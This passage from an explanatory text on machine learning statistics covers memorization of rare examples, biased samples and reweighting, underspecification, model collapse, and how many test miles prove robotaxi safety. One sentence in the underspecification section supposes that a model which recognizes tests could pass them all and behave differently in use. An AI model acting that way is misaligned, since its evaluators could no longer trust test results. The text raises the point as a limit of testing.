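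The most memorized reviews were unusual. In the most memorized tenth of negative reviews, 36% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23% in negative reviews overall. One of these reviews praised a film's premise before complaining about its clichés. In the sentence task, one heavily memorized example depended on treating "keyboard" and "piano" as the same instrument, a pairing that appeared only twice in the training data.

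Removing the most memorized 30% of reviews lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. Memorized examples were also more valuable than random ones in the other two tasks.

Zheng and Jiang estimated memorization with *influence functions*, which approximate the effect of removing an example without retraining the model. Usynin and colleagues prefer retraining, because influence functions rely on assumptions that deep networks violate, and their estimates often agree poorly with the true effect. This problem matters less for the removal test, because Zheng and Jiang retrained the model for it. Removing the top-ranked examples did more harm than removing random ones, which would not be expected if the scores were meaningless.

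### Combining rare features

In Feldman's theory, memorizing an example helps a model only with cases from the same subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows that it can also help with new combinations of rare features.

Their theorem covers a simple linear model. Each example contains a few of a very large number of possible features, and its label is the sum of those features' contributions. Rare features seldom occur together, so most examples contain at most one. The learner can work out the common features' contributions from other examples and subtract them from the label, which leaves the rare feature's contribution. If the labels have no noise, one appearance is enough, and the learner can then add up the contributions of several rare features that it has never seen together. With noisy labels, the estimated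 contribution of a feature seen once is off by roughly the noise in that one label, so the error grows with the number of such features in a case.

Zhou and colleagues also trained networks to predict the sum of the labels of three images. Most images were handwritten digits, but ten were characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each of the ten had a label from 0 to 9 and appeared exactly once in training. Each test case contained two of these characters, a combination that never occurred in training.

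Some networks trained freely and memorized the training data. Others trained with strong *weight decay*, a form of regularization that keeps a network's parameters small. The table gives the test loss, which is lower when the predicted sums are more accurate.

| How the network combines the images | Memorizing | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Adds three separate outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separate features, then one linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
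| Separate features, then two layers | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Processes all three images together | 22.97 | 23.65 |

The network that processed the images together also fitted the training data almost perfectly but failed on the new combinations. So memorization was not enough, and the network also needed a design that let it reuse what it had learned about each image. The comparison between the columns is less clear, because strong weight decay may harm a network in ways other than preventing memorization.

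The test cases also reused the ten character images from the training data, so they did not show whether the networks would recognize the characters in another person's handwriting. In a separate experiment, the digit 9 was rare in training and the test used new images of it. The three networks that processed images separately did well there too.

These networks are small, and Zhou and colleagues note that memorization can also hurt, for example when a rare feature is mislabeled or happens to occur with an unrelated one. But the results again illustrate why missing mass is not the same as error, since some networks did well on combinations they had never seen.

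### Mislabeled examples

A learner cannot distinguish a mislabeled singleton from a correctly labeled one. Feldman extends the theorem to this case with a margin κ, the probability that the observed label is correct minus the probability of the next most likely label. Ignoring a singleton then increases the expected error by κ × τ₁.

Suppose 20% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are replaced with labels drawn at random from the ten classes. The observed label is then correct 82% of the time, and each other label appears 2% of the time, so κ is 0.8. A learner should still memorize the label of every singleton, although about 18% of those labels will be wrong. In a common subpopulation, the other examples reveal the mistake, so memorizing a wrong label is unnecessary and can be harmful.

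Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that research on memorization groups rare but valid examples with errors. For fairness, they want systems to memorize the valid examples and suppress the errors. One proposal they review is to train several networks and check whether the networks agree about an example, since networks tend to agree more about valid rare cases than about outliers.

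This is compatible with the theorem, in which a singleton's observed label is the learner's best guide. A learner with more information can do better. For example, someone who has seen wasps elsewhere may recognize that a photograph labeled "bee" shows a wasp.

### Who pays for privacy and compression

Memorization creates a privacy risk because an attacker can sometimes work out from a model's behavior whether a particular person's record was in its training data. *Differential privacy*, a standard protection, limits how much any one example can change the probabilities of the possible results of training, which also limits how much the model can memorize that example. Compressing a model can similarly limit memorization.

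Feldman calculates what this costs when a method limits every memorization score to 0.5. The examples have ten classes and a Zipf distribution.

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest achievable error | Error added by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

Suppose a dataset contains 50,000 examples from a majority group and 10,000 from an equally varied minority group. The same limit lowers the minority's accuracy by more than twice as much as the majority's, and the minority's error was already higher. The last row shows that a group with more varied data also loses about twice as much accuracy, even if it has as many examples as the other group.

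Experiments from that period are consistent with this. Feldman cites work by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), who found that differential privacy reduced accuracy more for less well represented groups, and by Hooker and colleagues (2020), who found similarly uneven losses from compression. He also cites 2017 results in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, but from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed digits. Feldman expects better techniques to close part of this gap, but the theory implies that some of it will remain as long as the data have a long tail.

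One remedy he suggests is weaker limits for the groups that lose most, which would give people in those groups more accurate predictions but less privacy.

The theorem concerns only labels, but some tasks require a model to store much more. *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, a follow-up by Brown, Feldman and others, describes prediction problems in which every sufficiently accurate learner must encode nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including irrelevant details.

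### Objections to the theory

Some earlier evidence seemed to count against the theory. In 2017, Arpit and colleagues found that regularization could make networks worse at fitting random labels without much reducing their accuracy on real ones, and concluded that learning does not require memorization. Feldman replies that nearly all of their regularized networks must still have memorized many real labels, because they fitted the real training labels almost perfectly but got at least 22% of test images wrong. Only two of the regularization techniques left a noticeable training error (about 3%), and with both, networks that were worse at fitting random labels were also less accurate on new images.

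*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that Feldman's memorization score actually measures generalization, because it depends on whether a network can classify an image without having trained on it. The paper instead measures memorization by how accurately a network can learn random labels for its training images, and finds no correlation between this measure and Feldman's score.

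This is largely true of a network that fits all its training labels. The first probability in the definition is then 1, so the score is the chance that the network gets the image wrong when trained without it. But the long-tail theory needs this quantity, because it identifies labels that a network could not have inferred from the rest of the sample. The random-label test instead measures a network's general capacity to memorize.

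The model also rests on the strong assumptions that every case belongs to exactly one subpopulation and that all members of a subpopulation have the same label, whereas real categories overlap. Feldman shows that a small overlap changes the result only slightly. He has no theorem for larger overlaps, but argues that seeing one member of a subpopulation is still a reason to think that subpopulation is more common, and can make the member's label worth memorizing.

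The argument for memorization also assumes that the labels of unseen kinds are hard to predict. If a learner can infer a singleton's label from other examples, the theorem still holds, but it no longer implies that memorization is necessary.

The most important assumption is that learning one example changes predictions for similar ones. Without it, a network could in principle misclassify every training photograph and still do equally well on new ones, because the same photograph almost never turns up twice. Feldman therefore multiplies the penalty τ₁ by a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how closely the prediction for an example matches those for the rest of its subpopulation. The match is perfect for a learner that copies the label of the most similar training example, provided that members of a subpopulation resemble each other more than they resemble anything else. Feldman also proves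 a close match for certain linear classifiers, but for deep networks he argues only that it is likely. The CIFAR-100 experiment supports this argument, since removing the memorized photographs made the network much worse at classifying similar ones.

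## Samples drawn from the wrong distribution

Memorizing singletons helps only if similar cases turn up again. They may not if the sample is biased, meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the cases people will apply the rule to. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found an exact formula for the resulting error in estimating an average, the simplest kind of learning.

### Why size does not cure bias

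Suppose a pollster wants to know what fraction of N people would answer yes to a question, and n of them respond. Let G be 1 for each person who would answer yes and 0 for everyone else. Let R be 1 for each person who responds and 0 for everyone else. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that

sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between R and G across the whole population and σ is the standard deviation of G.

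The derivation starts from the sample average, which equals the population average of R × G divided by the population average of R, n/N. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by n/N. The covariance is the correlation of R and G times their standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √((n/N)(1 − n/N)), and dividing it by n/N gives √((N − n)/n). No step depends on why people responded, so the formula holds for every sample, as long as the recorded answers are true.

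In a population of 250 million adults, half of whom would answer yes, σ is 0.5. If 250,000 respond and ρ is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × √999 × 0.5, or about 8 percentage points. The 250,000 answers are therefore about as accurate as a random sample of 40 people, which has a standard error of 0.5/√40, also about 8 points.

The correlation of 0.005 is small mainly because hardly anyone responds, yet here it means that 116 of every 100,000 people who would answer yes respond, compared with 84 who would answer no. In a random sample, the correlation ρ is typically about 1/√N, or 0.00006 here, and the error is about 0.1 points.

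Under the formula, four times as many answers would halve the error only if ρ stayed the same, which it probably would not. If the pollster gets more answers from the same source, both response rates might rise fourfold, to 464 and 336 per 100,000. The sample would still be 58% yes, ρ would double to 0.01, and a million answers would still be about as accurate as 40 randomly sampled ones. But the usual 95% margin of error would shrink from 0.2 points to 0.1. Meng calls this the *Big Data Paradox*: as a biased sample grows, people become more confident in a wrong answer.

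The pollster cannot estimate ρ from the sample, because everyone in it has R = 1. The pollster can calculate it only once the true average is known, as after an election. Using a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump, whose voters were slightly less likely to report their preference. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would estimate his support about as accurately as answers from 400 randomly chosen voters.

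### Three vaccine surveys

In 2021 several surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compares large surveys with this official count, a comparison that is rarely possible.

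| Survey | Approximate responses | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4.2 points |

In April the Facebook survey's estimate was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. The official count may also have been wrong, but even a 10% error would change it by less than 10 percentage points. The smallest survey's 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and were far from the official figure.

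The surveys recruited people differently. Delphi-Facebook invited active Facebook users. The Census Bureau contacted only households for which it had an email address or mobile number, about 81% of those on its list. Ipsos recruited by post and gave tablets and internet access to people who had neither. In one round, leaving out the 21 respondents from this offline group would have raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point.

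A small sample does not by itself make a survey accurate. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the official figure. But *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports that in India, too, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was less accurate than one with 2,700.

*Big data, big problems* (2021) objects that the correlation in Meng's formula leaves out survey errors other than sampling bias and does not help judge whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. A constant bias would cancel out when one week is compared with the next, but here the bias grew, so both large surveys overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. They did become better at ranking the states. For Delphi-Facebook, the rank correlation with the official figures rose from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May.

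### Reweighting

If the data contain the right kinds of case in the wrong proportions, a learner can correct the proportions. It gives each case x the weight

w(x) = D_use(x) / D_data(x),

which is the probability of x in use divided by its probability in the data. For any quantity L(x), such as 1 if a rule is wrong about x and 0 if it is right,

Σ D_data(x) × w(x) × L(x) = Σ D_use(x) × L(x),

because D_data(x) cancels. The left side is an average over the distribution that the data came from, so the learner can estimate it from the sample. The right side is the rule's true error in use.

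Suppose 90% of a clinic's photographs show light skin and 10% show dark skin, but future patients will be evenly divided. A diagnostic rule is wrong on 5% of the light-skin photographs and 25% of the dark-skin ones, so its error is 7% on the clinic's photographs but will be 15% on the patients. To estimate the error on patients from the photographs, each photograph is weighted by its group's share of the patients divided by that group's share of the photographs. The weights are 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for light skin and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for dark skin. The weighted error is (0.9 × 0.56 × 5%) + (0.1 × 5 × 25%), or about 15%. A learner can also use these weights in training to fit a rule to the patients' mix of skin tones.

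Weighting makes an estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted cases then determine much of it. The usual measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*,

n / (1 + CV²),

where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. For the clinic, a thousand photographs have an effective sample size of 360.

The loss is far greater if the source in which 99.9% of the mammals lay eggs is used to study ordinary mammals, of which only 2% lay eggs. Each mammal that bears live young then gets a weight of 980, and each egg-layer gets a weight of 0.02. Ten thousand mammals from this source include only about ten that bear live young, so the effective sample size is also about ten.

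This formula measures only lost precision, not any bias that remains after weighting. It gives the 75,000 responses to the Census survey an effective sample size of about 16,000, but the survey's actual error implies one of fewer than 750. The Census Bureau had weighted by education and race, among other attributes, and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points.

Weights can correct only for attributes that somebody has recorded. Weighting by education and race works if, within each group, the people who respond resemble those who don't. Bradley and colleagues suspect that they differed in politics and rural residence, and neither large survey weighted by these attributes. To test how much the weights mattered, they reweighted one round of the Axios-Ipsos survey using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey mainly did. The reweighted survey overestimated vaccination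 by 2 points, compared with 11 for Facebook, so most of Axios-Ipsos's advantage in accuracy came from how it recruited respondents.

Reweighting cannot correct for kinds of case that the source never produces, because the data contain no examples to weight. The Census Bureau could not reach about 19% of the households on its list. Without assumptions about those households, even perfect answers from the other 81% would have narrowed the vaccination rate only to a 19-point range.

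### How much worse a rule can do elsewhere

A learner often has labeled data from one distribution and only unlabeled cases from the one that matters. A hospital may have plenty of scans from a new machine, for example, but no diagnoses for them yet. In *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), Shai Ben-David and colleagues bounded the error of a rule h from the class H in this situation:

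error of h in use ≤ error of h on the data's distribution + Δ + λ.

Δ measures how much the two distributions differ, based on disagreements between rules in H. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules, between how often the two rules disagree in use and how often they disagree on the data's distribution. λ is the lowest sum of error in use and error on the data's distribution that any single rule in H achieves.

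To see why the bound holds, let h* be the rule with that lowest total.

1. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two rules disagree.
2. They disagree in use at most Δ more often than on the data's distribution.
3. On the data's distribution, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so at most as often as their two errors added together.
4. Adding these up gives the error of h on the data's distribution, plus Δ, plus both errors of h*, which together are λ.

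The learner can estimate the error of h from its labeled data. It can also estimate Δ from unlabeled cases if H has a finite VC dimension and the samples are large enough. But it cannot measure λ, because that would require labels from the distribution of use.

For example, suppose two companies receive the same mix of messages, 30% of which are newsletters. One company wants the newsletters, and the other considers them spam. Comparing the companies' unlabeled messages would reveal no difference, so Δ is zero. But a perfect filter for the first company is wrong on 30% of messages at the second. Any filter misclassifies each newsletter at one company or the other, so λ is at least 30%.

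Δ is also of little use for networks that can fit any labels. If the cases met in deployment never occur in the data, two such networks can agree on all the data and disagree on every deployment case. Δ is then 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing.

### Averages and small groups

A rule can fail a small group even when the data have exactly the right proportions. Suppose the small group makes up 5% of cases, and the rule is right on 60% of them and on 98% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 96.1%. A PAC guarantee with an error tolerance of 5% would allow a rule to be wrong about everyone in the small group.

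Reporting accuracy separately for each group reveals the problem only if testers identified the group in advance and tested enough of its members. A test of 1,000 random cases includes only about 50 from the small group, so a measured accuracy of 60% for that group has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

Engineers can also train for the worst group, by minimizing the highest error in any group instead of the average error. Suppose the small group makes up 5% of the data. One rule has an error of 2% on the large group and 40% on the small one, and another has an error of 6% on both. The average errors are 3.9% and 6%, so ordinary training selects the first rule, while training for the worst group selects the second. If the two groups later become equally common, the first rule's average error rises to 21%, but the second rule's stays at 6%. Unlike reweighting, this method protects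 against a change in the groups' proportions without requiring engineers to know the new proportions.

In this example, the large group ends up with three times as many errors. This increase may bring no benefit if the small group is hard for reasons no rule can overcome, such as blurred photographs. A network that fits all its training labels makes no training errors in any group, so the method has nothing left to improve. Stopping training early or regularizing the network can restore a difference in training error between the groups.

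A simpler remedy is *oversampling*, in which engineers repeat rare cases in the training data. This distorts the predicted probabilities. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and engineers repeat their records until they make up half the training data. This multiplies the odds of disease in the data by 99. For a patient whose true chance is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, a model that has learned the new proportions perfectly gives odds of 11 to 1, or 92%. A doctor who flagged every patient with a predicted chance above 50% would flag everyone whose true chance is above 1%.

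Dividing the predicted odds by 99 solves this problem, and the model ranks patients in the correct order either way. But oversampling, like boosting, cannot add rare cases that the sample lacks.

### Equal scores, different behavior

Data can point to the wrong answer or contain too little information about some group. They can also fail to determine which of many equally good rules a learner ends up with. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

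"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" (D'Amour et al., 2020) describes training the same image classifier, ResNet-50, fifty times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The seed determines arbitrary details of training, such as the network's initial parameters. All fifty networks did almost equally well on the usual test, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary images hardly predicted its score on the corrupted ones. The size of the effect depended on the type of change, and brightening the images raised the standard deviation only to 0.3 points.

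PAC guarantees concern only D, the distribution that the training samples are drawn from. Two rules that are each wrong on 1% of cases drawn from D can disagree on at most 2% of those cases, but they can disagree on every case that D never produces.

A different problem arises when the wrong rule works well on the training data. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped on the training data, so retraining with another seed would probably produce the same fault. With underspecification, by contrast, some of the networks may be fine, but the ordinary test cannot identify them.

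D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in medicine and language. The performance of ten networks for detecting eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The researchers also trained versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All the versions were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but some relied much more than others on which occupations employ more women.

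More recent models show the same pattern. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted Granite-Speech-2B, a language model that transcribes speech, six times with different random seeds. On new recordings from the audiobook collection used for training, the word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, which was not in the training data, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the audiobooks did worst on Common Voice.

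The seed also affected the gaps in error rate between groups of speakers. The error rate for Black speakers, the highest of any group, varied by 4.68 points between seeds. A confidence interval calculated from a single run was only 1.76 points wide, because it accounted for the choice of recordings but not for randomness in training. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech instead of 460 hours reduced the seed's effect on these gaps but did not eliminate it. In a smaller test with three seeds, the error rates of an 8-billion-parameter version differed by 0.06 points on the audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

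Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, compared 278 small language models that differed only in their random seeds. The models were pretrained on statements about distances and other geometric relations between cities, and their final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between cities in the same part of the world and tested it on angles between cities in different parts. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 models exceeded 30%, and just two of them were among the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss, about the number expected by chance.

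The successful models had formed a better internal map of the cities. When Yang and Park trained a poor model to copy a good model's internal representation, it generalized better, but training it to copy the good model's outputs did not help. They found that copying representations also helped in two Pythia language models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters.

Models trained with different random seeds can differ more on rare material than on common material. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that language models with different seeds came to agree on frequent words faster and more reliably than on infrequent ones.

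How much the choice between equally accurate models matters depends on the task. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that many such models may make mostly the same predictions, so they can disagree far less than a worst-case analysis suggests. Training several models and comparing their answers helps find cases where they disagree, but not mistakes they share. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that some X-rays remained consistently misclassified when models were combined.

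In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that standard tests cannot provide enough assurance about widely used AI systems, because two networks with the same score may compute their answers in different ways. In an extreme case, a model that recognizes tests could pass all of them and still behave differently in use. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want researchers to study how training data shape a network's internal structure, though they acknowledge the view that this may prove intractable.

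### Training on generated data

Generative models can change the distribution that later models learn from, because much of their output ends up on the web. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that rare cases disappear first when models are trained on the output of earlier models.

Suppose a model learns the exact frequencies in a sample of 100 animals and generates 100 new ones, the next model learns from those, and so on. Egg-laying mammals make up 1% of the original distribution, so the first sample has a 37% chance of containing none. The chance that they have disappeared rises to about 53% by the second generation and about 84% by the tenth. Once they are gone, no later model can generate them. Common kinds can drift to zero in the same way, but this usually takes much longer. Eventually only one kind remains,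 and each kind's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share.

Each model in this example describes its own sample correctly, so the loss comes entirely from repeated sampling. Real models also introduce errors. Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text from the one before. The later models predicted real articles less well. They produced more text that was highly probable under the first model, along with some that the first model would never have produced. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

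Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that new data are usually added to old data instead of replacing them. They trained successive generations of language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on short stories. When they replaced the training stories with ones generated by the previous model, the models got steadily worse at predicting real test stories. When they instead added the generated stories to all the earlier ones, including the originals, the models did as well as before or better.

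They also proved this for a simple linear model. When each generation's data replaces the old data, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. When the data accumulates, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data, so its noise shifts the result by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the expected squared error stays below 1.65 times that of the first generation.

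Rare details can disappear even when the average error stays limited. In the same study, models trained on accumulated pictures of faces still produced both men and women, but no longer seemed to produce glasses and other accessories.

Later papers disagree about how serious the problem is, partly because they define "model collapse" differently. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions and argues that the bleakest predictions assume developers delete all their old data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, models can stay close to the truth even as the share of real data shrinks toward zero. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that such conditions are necessary even when developers add new data to the old.

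By a stricter standard, even small amounts of generated data can be harmful. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which training data that is as little as 0.1% synthetic can stop a model from improving further. The model's error can still be limited, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

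Counting rare cases may not reveal their loss. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained image generators on small sets that mixed fresh real pictures of clothing with generated ones, and added random noise to some of the generated pictures. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had caused the classifier to label other items as bags and had made actual bags less typical.

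Filtering out bad synthetic data can also make the problem worse. If a hospital keeps only generated records that resemble those of its own patients, it discards realistic records of diseases it has never treated. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, prove that selecting data by its similarity to an incomplete reference speeds up the loss of diversity. They reduce the damage by building a shared reference from several institutions' data without pooling the records.

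## What a test without failures proves

Suppose a company tests its chatbot on 1,000 prompts drawn at random from those users send, and the chatbot handles every one safely. The measured failure rate is zero, and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero too, which wrongly implies that the company knows the rate exactly. A chatbot that fails on one prompt in 10,000 would pass the same test about 90% of the time.

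### The rule of three

Testers can instead work out how high the failure rate could be before a clean result became surprising. A clean test is a sample that missed every failure. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of this is about e^(−pn), as for any rare event, and it falls to 5% when

pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.

Under the *rule of three*, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

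The limit for 1,000 clean prompts is 0.3%. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 3 million failures. The true rate may be far lower, but this test can't show it. The company would need a billion clean prompts to bring the limit down to three failures in a billion uses.

The rule of three is the PAC formula for a class that contains a single rule. In that case ln|H| is zero, so n = (1/ε) ln(1/δ), which is about 3/ε when δ is 5%. The rule of three therefore applies only if the system is fixed before the test. If the company tests twenty versions of its chatbot and releases one that passes, ln|H| is ln 20, or about 3. This raises the numerator from 3 to 6 and doubles the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.6%.

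The 95% describes the test rather than any particular chatbot that passes it. If each of a company's chatbots failed on 0.4% of prompts, about 2% of the chatbots would pass the test, and the rule would be wrong about all of those.

A single failure raises the limit to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. Engineers who fix a fault and keep counting trials from where they stopped are using the wrong formula, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

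### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles in about six years.

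This is the minimum, for cars that never kill anyone. Other goals take much longer.

| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Measure a rate like this to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Show a 20% improvement on this rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

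Measuring a failure rate requires enough failures to count. The chance variation in a count is about its square root, so estimating a death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that many deaths would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving.

To show a 20% improvement, testers must distinguish 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles from 1.09. With five billion miles, they would have an even chance of detecting the difference, and with the 11 billion in the table, an 80% chance. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

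Kalra and Paddock concluded that before releasing self-driving cars, developers could not prove through test-driving alone that the cars would cause few enough deaths and injuries. One company has since driven the minimum distance, or nearly, but mostly while carrying paying passengers.

### Waymo's record on injuries

Waymo runs robotaxis in several American cities. In June 2026, it published results for more than 220 million miles without a human driver, through March (Waymo, 2026). Its cars had been in 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. In its next release, which covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026, the reduction was 95%.

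At the published rates, human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over that distance, while Waymo had 3. If Waymo's expected number were also 58, the chance of three or fewer would be below 1 in 10²⁰. Waymo may still have been somewhat lucky, but if its expected number were above 7.8, three or fewer would happen less than 5% of the time, so the reduction is probably at least 87%. Waymo had about 180 crashes causing injuries of any severity, compared with about 1,020 expected for human drivers.

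The precision of Waymo's safety comparison with human drivers depends on how many crashes Waymo had and how many it would have been expected to have, not on its share of all driving. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) objects that Waymo's mileage is tiny next to the three trillion miles that Americans drive each year, but this matters little for precision. Waymo makes the same point with a calculation in which enlarging the human comparison group beyond 100 million miles hardly changes the margin of error.

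### Choosing the human benchmark

The 58 crashes are an estimate that Waymo made from police reports and traffic counts, not an observed count. How Waymo made the estimate is a larger source of doubt than chance.

Location has a large effect on the human benchmark for serious crashes, which is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Waymo weights each part of a city by how much its cars drive there, much as a pollster reweights a sample. Even if the low Phoenix rate applied everywhere, human drivers would have had 27 serious crashes over the same distance, and the reduction would be 89%.

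Unreported crashes affect the comparison with human drivers for minor injuries. Waymo has to report every injury crash to the federal government, while human drivers don't report about 32% of theirs to the police. Waymo adjusts its estimate of the human injury crash rate upward to account for this. Without the correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark for serious crashes includes no such correction.

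The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Some critics cited by Infobae think the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data count against this view. Waymo describes a study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than recent models, which usually have better safety features.

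Another objection is that Waymo's cars often drive empty, with nobody inside to injure. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, who points out that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. But Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle also fell by 82%.

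When Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers, it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes one from October 2025. A Waymo that was not approved for freeways took a wrong route onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right lane. A driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Police data on human drivers also leave out untouched vehicles, but the rule could still favor Waymo if robotaxis stop in strange places more often than people do. The effect is probably small, since only 2 of the 78 injury or airbag crashes in that review were of this kind. In 48 of the 78, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

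Most of these figures come from Waymo. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* describes an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. The study found a 68% lower crash rate than for human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small. The study also counted crashes that caused damage but no injuries, so the 68% figure is not directly comparable with the 82% figure. Both are large reductions, and there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where they operate.

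### Counting deaths

Deaths are much rarer. At the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause an average of 2.4 deaths in 220 million miles, and a fleet that was no safer would have none about 9% of the time. For 271.3 million miles, the figures are 3.0 deaths and 5%. A fleet with no deaths would therefore have nearly met the 275-million-mile minimum by June 2026.

Waymo's record includes fatal crashes if one counts every crash that involved its cars. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes the first, which happened in San Francisco in January 2025 when an empty Waymo had stopped at a red light. The second was in Tempe, Arizona, that September. According to the crash report that Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, a motorcycle ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing for a pedestrian. The motorcyclist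 fell into the road, and a passing car struck the rider and drove off. The report lists the crash as a fatality, with a warning that involvement does not establish fault.

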